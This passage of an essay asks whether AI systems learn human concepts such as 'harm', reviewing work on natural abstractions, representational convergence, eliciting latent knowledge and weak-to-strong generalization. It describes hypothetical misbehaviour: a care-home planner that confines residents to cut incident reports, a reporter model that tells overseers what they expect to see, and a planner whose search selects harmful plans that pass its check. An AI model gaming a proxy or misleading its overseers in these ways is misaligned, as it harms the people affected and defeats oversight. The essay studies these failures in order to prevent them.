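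Suppose a care home uses an AI system to plan its residents' days and tells it to avoid harm. The system learned what harm is from incident reports, which mostly describe falls, burns and wrong doses of medicine. It therefore keeps residents in their rooms, where few accidents happen. Incident reports drop, so the system appears to be doing well by the only available measure. The residents' families would call the confinement a harm, but no later result, like the outcome of a Go game or a heart scan, will settle the dispute.

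Such disputes would be rare if learning systems tended to arrive at human concepts by themselves, and some researchers have argued that they do.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that very different minds and machines will learn them. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against it, describes the summaries as "relatively low-dimensional", meaning they contain far fewer numbers than the thing they summarise. For example, the air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone deciding whether to open a window only needs to know the air's temperature.

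Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a more exact definition in their work on "natural latents", which Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists among the outputs of this research programme. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system. In the exact case, a quantity $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f(X_1)=g(X_2)$$

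The left equation means that once we know $\Lambda$, observing one part doesn't help us predict the other. The right equation means we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and we toss it 1,000 times. Once we know which kind of coin it is, the first 500 tosses don't help us predict the last 500. We can also identify the coin from either half alone, with an error rate of a few in a million. These two properties make the coin's bias very nearly a natural latent. The result of the first toss isn't one, because we can't work it out from the last 500.

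Two learners that each find a natural latent must find the same one. Suppose one uses $\Lambda$ and the other uses $M$. Given $M$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are too. But these two quantities are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. So $M$ determines $\Lambda$, and by the same argument $\Lambda$ determines $M$. The learners may name the two kinds of coin differently, but they will sort coins the same way.

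"Dog" may be close to a natural latent, since a learner could work out the typical anatomy of dogs from any large group of them. "Harm" is a weaker candidate because a broken hip, an insult and a stolen pension have little in common physically. But people often write about harm, so a system might learn the concept from any large sample of their writing. It would then have learned how people use the word, including their mistakes and disagreements.

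### Objections to the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticised the programme for using definitions that depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose 1,000 birds fly north at about 10 metres per second, with small individual variations. We can work out the flock's speed from any half of the birds, so it is nearly a natural latent. We could instead describe the flight by the flock's average speed and each bird's deviation from it. This description contains the same information, but only one of its variables records the flock's speed, so the speed no longer qualifies as one.

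Wentworth replied that physics supplies the right variables, because things mostly affect what is near them. He accepted other criticisms, including that the theorems concerned infinitely large systems and that the theory did not explain how a mind or network would encode an abstraction. Chan and colleagues also worried that nobody had run major experiments, although the hypothesis is mostly a claim about what real systems learn.

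### Comparing pictures with captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about neural networks and supports it with measurements. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. The paper hypothesizes that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

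To test this, the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten were the same in both cases. With $n$ pairs and $k$ neighbours, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big|N_{\text{picture}}(i)\cap N_{\text{caption}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

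Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16. On average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with about 0.1 matches expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. For one family of training methods in an idealised world, they also derive what the networks would converge on. The similarity of two things $a$ and $b$ would depend on how often they occur together:

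$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose 2% of photographs show a cow, 10% show pasture and 1.5% show both. If cows and pasture were unrelated, only 0.2% would show both, so $K=\log 7.5\approx 2$. If captions mention whatever the photographs show, a language model trained on the captions will learn the same value as a vision model trained on the photographs. Both models will then associate cows with pasture. This association holds for most cows, but it also makes a classifier miss a cow on a beach. Convergence between networks is therefore poor evidence that their shared category is the one people intended.

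Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that pictures and text contain different information. For example, a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Moral concepts may be among the least likely to converge between pictures and text.

### Newer measurements

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. One reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match. To correct for chance, the three researchers shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded, then measured the similarity scores again. After the correction, the convergence largely disappeared in measures of the overall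 arrangement, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned that agreement in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The table gives the agreement between one vision model and one language model.

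| Size of the collection | Ten nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a result of using more data. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

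They also tested 55 language models, using reasoning and knowledge tests to measure ability, and found that recent models do not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend depends on the captions. Language models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated with their agreement with a vision model at 0.66 when people had written detailed captions, and at 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement. Even with good captions, agreement was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items, so their result doesn't show agreement about fine details.

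The disagreement may partly depend on how strict the comparison is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that relations between items generally converge as models grow, both among neighbours and across the whole collection, but that the trend weakens as the comparison requires closer numerical agreement.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a concept from one model works in another. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words, not including "elephant" or "dog", to fit a rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model that had only processed text, rotated it, and added it to a second model's internal activity as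 that model processed a photograph of a dog. The second model answered "elephant".

Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than a similarity score. The method also worked on image classifiers trained without text, where it raised the score of the intended class above almost all the others. But those classifiers had learned from ImageNet's labels, so people had already supplied the categories. A shared direction for "elephant" also doesn't guarantee a shared boundary for "harm". Broad agreement about harm is of little use, because a system could agree with people that burns are harmful and birthday parties aren't, and still disagree about whether locking a door is.

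### Comparing networks with people

Even if different networks form similar concepts, those concepts may not match people's. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that making vision models larger had essentially no effect on how well they matched people's judgements of similarity. Training data and the training objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

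Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind such differences. They used 4.7 million answers from people who had seen three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and picked the one that didn't belong. They calculated 20 million answers for an image classifier by finding the two pictures with the most similar representations and counting the third as the odd one out. They used the same statistical method on both sets of answers to find the properties, or dimensions, that best predicted them.

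The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. People's dimensions mostly concerned what an object is or what it is for, whereas more of the network's concerned shape, colour or a mixture of appearance and meaning. Overall, the network's similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55 with people's.

One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals. Heatmaps highlighted suitable parts of the pictures, and images that the researchers generated to score highly on a dimension matched the names people had given it. But when Florian Mahner and colleagues compared the animal dimension directly with the human one, they found that some animals scored very low on the network's dimension and that other things, including cages and mesh, scored high. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Mahner says that standard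 techniques would have missed the difference.

Perhaps the network had linked cages to animals because they often appear together, though the study doesn't establish this. The study also relied mainly on an old network, VGG-16. The researchers found the same emphasis on appearance in four other networks, but it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from pictures with descriptions. The result is therefore better evidence about how to check a concept than about how far today's systems differ from people. Someone who inspects only the highest-scoring examples can easily give a category a human name that doesn't fit.

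Language models seem to come closer to human concepts in some respects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and found 66 dimensions that aligned strongly with human ones. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, 2025) found that people's similarity judgements of pictures and of language share a structure. Networks trained to match pictures to a language model's representations predicted this structure better than networks trained to name categories did.

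How closely language models match people varies with the subject. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five language models with 20 people who rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models were closer to people, but size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity. The models separated animacy from the other dimensions more than people did, while space was the dimension that stood out most in people's ratings. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's individual ratings fairly well but the relations between those ratings less well. Groups of people correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, whereas the models reached only 0.55 to 0.75 for sarcasm and Gen Z slang, even in the study where they did better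 on these.

### Why rare differences matter

Average agreement between AI and human concepts is not enough for a system that plans, because it will search for unusual cases rather than only judge typical ones. Suppose it wrongly accepts one plan in 10,000 as harmless. The risk is small if it considers one plan, but if it compares a million, it will wrongly accept about 100. If harmful plans tend to be cheaper and it chooses the cheapest plan that passes, it will probably choose one of those 100.

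*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 disagreement about whether better training can remove such errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, expected learned categories to keep odd exceptions that a powerful search would find. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that training on deliberately difficult cases would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

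The post slightly favours Christiano's view, partly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small alterations to pictures, then searched for larger alterations that still caused errors. These also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not, so the networks' category boundaries had moved closer to human ones. But this training requires a limit on the changes and a correct label for each altered picture. As a commenter points out, a system that can change anything in the world has no such limit, and asking people for labels is slow and may reproduce their errors. KataGo's developers could get labels from the rules of Go, but new attackers still found rings of stones that it misjudged.

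### Finding the human concept inside a system

If a system has learned something close to a human concept, people might be able to locate it and use it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the difficulty of doing this with a hypothetical system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may be able to predict that the diamond is gone, but the people still see a diamond.

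The proposal is to train a second model, called a reporter, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases:

- one that translates what the system has worked out about the diamond
- one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say

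Reporting where the diamond is and reporting what people believe about it give different answers only when the camera misleads people, which is when people need the reporter. The botanist's leaves pose the same problem. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope, because the system probably has a fairly simple internal representation of where the diamond is. But the system may also have a good model of what people believe.

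In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could still recover most of the correct answers. This is encouraging, but the test was simple because the researchers knew the answers and had caused the errors themselves.

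In the care home case, a good reporter could reveal that a plan would keep residents in their rooms. People could then decide for themselves whether this counts as harm.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, has worked on what a system should do when its training examples no longer determine the concept. He calls this concept extrapolation. In one of the company's examples, every smiling face in the training pictures has the word "happy" written on it, and every sad face has the word "sad". A classifier could learn to classify the pictures by either the expression or the word. If it is then given a picture of a smiling face marked "sad", it should detect that both rules fit its training data and find out which one people meant.

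The care-home system could do something similar. "Prevent injuries" and "prevent injuries without confining anyone" may both fit the incident reports, but only the second rules out locking the doors, so the system should ask before it acts. But in any new case, some of the rules that fit the examples will conflict, and a system that asked about every conflict would never stop asking. It needs to learn which differences people care about, and the category it learns may also differ from ours.

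### Learning from weaker supervisors

People may also have to train systems that are better than they are at the task. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied an analogous problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small language model label examples, trained a much larger one on those labels, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. They measured the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

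$$\frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels}-\text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

If a small model is right 60% of the time, and a large model is right 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. The large models usually did better than the small models that supervised them. On language tasks, they recovered much of the gap, especially when the training encouraged them to keep answers they were confident about. They recovered far less when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is the task closest to learning human values.

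Later work by Moses Charikar and colleagues, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), explains when such an improvement is possible. Let $w$ be the weak model's answers, $s$ the strong model's and $t$ the true ones, and let $d$ be the average squared difference. Under certain conditions,

$$d(s,t)\le d(w,t)-d(s,w)$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the strong model differs from the supervisor by 0.12, the strong model's error is at most 0.08, so error falls by at least the amount of disagreement. The main conditions are that the strong model can represent the true answers and that it fits the supervisor's labels as closely as its features allow. It improves on the supervisor because it can't reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. A model that can reproduce them all doesn't improve on the supervisor, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers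 learned more of the annotators' errors.

These results show that a learner can sometimes correct its labels, but researchers could confirm the correction only because they had better labels to compare it with. If a system disagreed with people about what is harmful, checking it the same way would require someone to know the true answers.

### Whether to defer to a system about values

Professional Go players changed their category of a good opening when AlphaGo's differed. One view is that we should be prepared to change our moral categories too when an AI's differ.

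The best argument for this is that people have applied their moral categories wrongly, even by their own standards. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Trials then found that babies who received a strong painkiller had weaker stress reactions and fewer complications. The doctors had wanted to avoid suffering but had misjudged where it occurred. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning also leads people to extend their concern beyond their own group, because they can't justify stopping there. A system that knew more and noticed more inconsistencies might find such mistakes earlier than we do.

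The opposing view is that people's own values determine what belongs in a value category, with no independent standard to check it against. Go players agree in advance on what counts as winning, so a program can demonstrate that an unpopular opening works. Nothing similar determines how much freedom is worth giving up for safety. If the care home's residents understand all the consequences and still prefer to risk a fall, it is hard to say what a system could discover that would make them wrong. Bernard Williams makes a related argument in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who decide the universe would be better without us, and thinks a person who sided with them would have misunderstood what human values are for.

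The newborn example supports deference less than it seems to. Doctors had reason to change their practice because of trials that others could check, not because someone with better judgement told them to. The example supports letting a system propose corrections and testing the factual claims behind them. But the opposing view, that people are the authority on values, doesn't settle which people. Informed people disagree about values, and some of those affected by a decision, such as newborns and animals, can't take part in the discussion.

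In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky suggested as a compromise that a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. This keeps people as the standard but replaces their actual judgement with a prediction. Nobody can fully check that prediction, because the better-informed people it describes don't exist.

Even if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, we would need a reason to believe that a system's category tracks them, and training on human labels is only a reason to believe that it tracks the labels. The system's ability to persuade us isn't enough either, since participants in the railway experiments approved of irrelevant cues when the examples looked consistent. People's judgement has no independent check either, but if they wrongly reject a correction, they can usually accept it later. If they hand the decision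 to a system with a faulty category, they may not be able to take it back. Caution also has a drawback, because anyone harmed by the present mistake has to wait for it to be corrected.

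## Combining the tests

Psychologists have long had to measure qualities that, like harm, no instrument records directly. Someone who writes an anxiety test has no list of correct scores to check it against, and a psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers assume lies behind people's scores. They proposed that, to show a test measures a construct, researchers work out what its scores should and shouldn't be related to, and check as many of these predictions as they can.

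### How psychologists validate a measure

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and, just as importantly, are unrelated to social class and career aims.

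A measure can eventually overrule the judgement that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer, which people first trusted because mercury expanded when things felt hotter. Different observers also got the same reading, samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists later explained why heat expands mercury. If a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one but the thermometer shows the same temperature for both, we conclude that our sense of touch is wrong. A learned category could overrule a human label in the same way, but only if evidence independent of that label supports it.

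Cronbach and Meehl also preferred to estimate how far a test measures a construct instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which has nothing to do with creativity as the researchers define it. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at practical puzzles, at least 36% is probably relevant. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. A similar estimate would suit the knee-pain network, which could be detecting both joint damage and race.

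Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait should agree, and measures of different traits should not agree too closely. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected something about the method, perhaps how much the classmates liked each child. The heart models for different valve diseases have a similar problem, because their predictions were much more alike than the diseases were.

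A measure can pass both checks and still be useless because information that is easier to get works just as well. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace "incremental validity" to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use must improve on brief interviews and simple biographical facts. By this standard, a network that flags heart patients has to identify them better than age alone does.

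However, a measure can improve a prediction without capturing anything new. Suppose two radiologists grade knees by the same signs, and each makes random errors as large as the real differences between knees. One radiologist's grade explains half the variation in actual damage, and the average of the two grades explains two-thirds. The second radiologist improves the prediction without seeing anything the first couldn't. Likewise, a network that improves a prediction based on a doctor's grade may be detecting familiar signs with different errors. For the same reason, adjusting for a badly recorded confounder removes only part of its influence.

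Psychologists often skip these checks. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Causes and biomarkers

Epidemiologists often have to decide whether something causes a disease without being able to run an experiment. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, suggested nine things to consider:

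- how strong the association is
- whether different studies find it
- whether it is specific to one disease
- whether the supposed cause comes first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether a mechanism is plausible
- whether the claim fits what else is known about the disease
- whether an experiment supports it
- whether there are similar known cases

Bradford Hill did not require a true cause to pass all of these, and he noted that plausibility depends on the biological knowledge of the day. His point about plausibility is a reason not to reject a model's category just because no doctor can explain it.

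Bradford Hill's decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the disease occurs. A diagnostic sign doesn't have to meet this standard. A shadow on an X-ray is a good sign of a tumour, even though erasing it wouldn't cure the patient. The standard does apply once someone proposes to treat the sign itself.

Medical regulators make the intended use part of the question. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a biological state, such as a protein in the blood or the size of an organ on a scan. Under a law from 2016, a company or research group can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to "qualify" a biomarker for drug development. The applicant must state a context of use, meaning what the biomarker is for and in which patients, and the FDA judges the evidence against that use. In 2016, for example, the FDA qualified the total volume of the kidneys as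 a way to choose patients for trials in polycystic kidney disease, because it helps to predict whose kidneys will get worse. A company that wanted to use a change in kidney volume as proof that its drug worked would need further evidence. (A diagnostic network sold to hospitals goes through the separate rules for medical devices.)

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why it matters how a category is used. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial's results, published in 1991, covered about 1,500 patients, about half of whom took one of two such drugs while the rest took a placebo. In the drug group 63 patients died, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The extra beats did help predict who was likely to die, but suppressing them with these drugs caused more deaths.

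### When agreement counts

Triangulation means investigating the same question with several different methods, and Buckner recommends it for neural networks. If networks with many different designs all respond to a feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one design. He also points out that researchers who don't know which design choices produce which artefacts won't know what to vary.

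Agreement is strong evidence only if the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose a test passes 80% of real patterns and 10% of false ones, so that a real pattern is 8 times as likely to pass. If $p$ is the chance of passing one such test and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two, the chance of passing both is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The table applies this separately to real and false patterns.

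| Correlation between the tests | Real patterns that pass both | False patterns that pass both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% | 13 |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8 |

When two tests are fully correlated, the second adds nothing. Campbell and Fiske describe a set of personality ratings in which staff and teammates agreed with each other more than either group agreed with people's ratings of themselves. The staff had been able to see the teammates' ratings before making their own, which probably explains part of the agreement. The Go programs that all misjudged rings of stones also agreed without being independent.

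### Thirteen detectors on the same X-rays

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) provides software that combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. The methods examine a network's representations for traces of an attribute such as sex, age or race. One method, a probe, trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. Another clusters similar representations and looks for bias among the clusters.

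Cajas and colleagues first tried 12 detectors on random numbers in which they had planted a difference between two groups. Three detectors raised an alarm every time, even when there was no difference, and four never did, however large the difference was. The researchers recommend relying on agreement among detectors. Their rule that at least seven of the 12 must raise an alarm gave no false alarms on pure noise and caught every medium or large difference, but it missed the small ones. Since three detectors always raised an alarm and four never did, the rule in effect required alarms from four of the other five.

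They then ran 13 detectors on real chest X-rays. In CheXpert, a public collection, six or seven of the 13 found traces of race in each of the seven networks tested. Without the three that always raise an alarm, this falls to three or four out of ten. In another collection, MIMIC-CXR, five detectors found traces of race in a network called RAD-DINO, but three of them were the ones that always raise an alarm. A fourth had done the same on noise when each representation contained 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's contain 768. That leaves only the clustering method, so the five detections provide about as much evidence as one.

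In another disagreement between the detectors, the probes found sex in most of the networks but race in none. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks store sex in a simple form that a probe can read, and race in a more scattered one. This is plausible, but Gichoya and colleagues had taken a network trained to detect disease and recovered race from it by training only a new final layer, which is much the same as using a probe. The cut-off for an alarm or the sample size (at most 2,000 scans) may explain the difference. In MIMIC-CXR, the researchers had also combined all non-white patients into one group. A probe's failure to find race is therefore weak evidence that race is absent.

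Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect agreement between the detectors would show only that a network encodes an attribute, not that the network relies on it.

### Which test excludes which explanation

Listing the other explanations for a model's success and identifying which tests could exclude each one is more useful than counting how many tests a pattern passes, because a count treats all tests as equal and interchangeable. In the table, "yes" means that if a pattern passes a well-run test of that kind, that explanation is unlikely. "Label error" means that the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, and "irrelevant" means that the pattern is real but doesn't serve the purpose.

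| Test | Chance | Site | Patient demographics | Label error | Processing artefact | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same source | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| New site with different equipment | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no |
| Masking or editing a suspected cue | no | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Adjusting for recorded factors | no | partly | partly | no | no | no |
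| An outcome that annotators don't decide | no | no | no | yes | no | partly |
| Measuring the pattern with another instrument | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Randomised trial of using the pattern | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Patient demographics are the hardest to rule out, because testing at a new site rarely removes them and adjusting for them requires accurate records. Such records are easy to keep for age but not for income or living conditions.

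Randomised trials (last row), which doctors regard as the best evidence there is, show whether using a model helps, but not what the model detects. If doctors had been paying too little attention to their patients' age, a model that detected only age could pass a trial. That may be good enough for the hospital, but the model would not have found a new sign of disease.

Researchers can measure a pattern with another instrument only if they know what the pattern is, as with the vessel branches that Delavari and colleagues counted. If nobody can describe the pattern, they can only try networks of very different kinds.

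### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine the results of several tests. It starts with the odds that a pattern is real and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each test. The ratio is the share of real patterns that would pass the test divided by the share of false ones that would. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test passed | Real patterns that pass | False patterns that pass | Likelihood ratio |
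|---|---|---|---|
| New site | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Masking | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Adjusted patient outcomes | 75% | 15% | 5 |

Suppose that one in five patterns of this kind is real, so the odds before testing are 1 to 4. After the pattern passes all three tests, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 4\times 2\times 5=10$$

or 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

Now suppose the researchers learn that the new site uses the same scanners as the old one. If the false patterns come from the scanners, they will pass the test there as often as real ones. Passing is then no longer evidence that a pattern is real, so the test's ratio is 1 instead of 4. The odds drop to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

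With the original figures, 20% of real patterns and 80% of false ones fail at the new site, so a failure there divides the odds that a pattern is real by four. A pattern that failed there but passed the other two tests would have about a 38% probability of being real. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a failed prediction may mean that the measure is wrong, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment was poor. They allow researchers to revise the theory but require fresh data to test the revision.

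Each test's ratio has to account for the tests the pattern has already passed. Suppose half of all false patterns are hospital markers and half are signs of age. Testing at a new site and masking the markers each exclude every hospital marker but no sign of age, and real patterns always pass both tests. Each test alone has a ratio of 2. Multiplying them gives 4, but the correct ratio for both together is still 2, because the same false patterns pass both. Adjusting for age would exclude the remaining false patterns, so it would add more than another test for hospital markers, however well that test is done.

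The starting odds matter just as much. If only one pattern in a hundred were real, the probability after the same three passes would be 29%. Such low odds are a realistic worry when a program searches through thousands of features, as C-Path did with breast tumours. Researchers could estimate the starting odds from how often earlier findings by the same method held up. In most fields nobody has kept such a record, so the calculation is more useful for showing which assumption matters most than for giving an exact probability. Cronbach and Meehl similarly thought that a single number could rarely express how valid a measure is.

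### How much proof each use needs

Whether 91% or 71% is enough depends on what people will do with the pattern. If acting on a real pattern brings a benefit $B$ and acting on a false one does harm $C$, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that the pattern is real exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

The table again uses invented figures.

| Use | Harm if false, compared with benefit if real | Probability needed |
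|---|---|---|
| Starting a research project | one-ninth as large | 10% |
| Choosing a treatment | 3 times as large | 75% |
| Setting an autonomous system's goal | 99 times as large | 99% |

A research project can begin with a pattern that is probably false, because a mistake wastes only time and money and the project should expose it. With these figures, the pattern in the example would justify a treatment before the discovery about the scanners, when it stood at 91%, but not after. Real treatments vary, and a harmless tablet needs less evidence than an operation.

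Bradford Hill made the same point about causes of disease. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because a mistake would do little harm. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. In psychology, Cronbach and Meehl wanted good evidence for a test before psychologists used it to make final decisions about a person. Until then, they would allow it in research, or as a source of suggestions that other evidence must confirm.

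An autonomous system's goal needs more evidence partly because the system may act on a mistaken category thousands of times before anyone notices, and some of those actions may be irreversible. A doctor who doubts a model's flag can order another test. For an autonomous system, the harm in the table could therefore be much more than 99 times the benefit.

Even with a higher threshold, the tests only measure how well a pattern predicts something while nobody is trying to change the pattern, and a system with a goal will try to change it. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching for school tests. The score remains a good measure of ability if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but not if it improves only the score. A system that pursues a score is in effect constantly coaching for it, and the heart-attack trial showed that this can do serious harm even when the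 warning sign is real.

Before anyone makes a learned category a system's goal, researchers therefore need to test what happens when the system pushes the score as high as it can. They could test this in a simulation or on a small, reversible scale, and check whether the outcome people care about also improves. They should also search for ways to raise the score that make the outcome worse, as the attackers did with KataGo. For a goal such as avoiding harm, people have to judge the results themselves, so the trial has to be small enough for them to examine what the system did.
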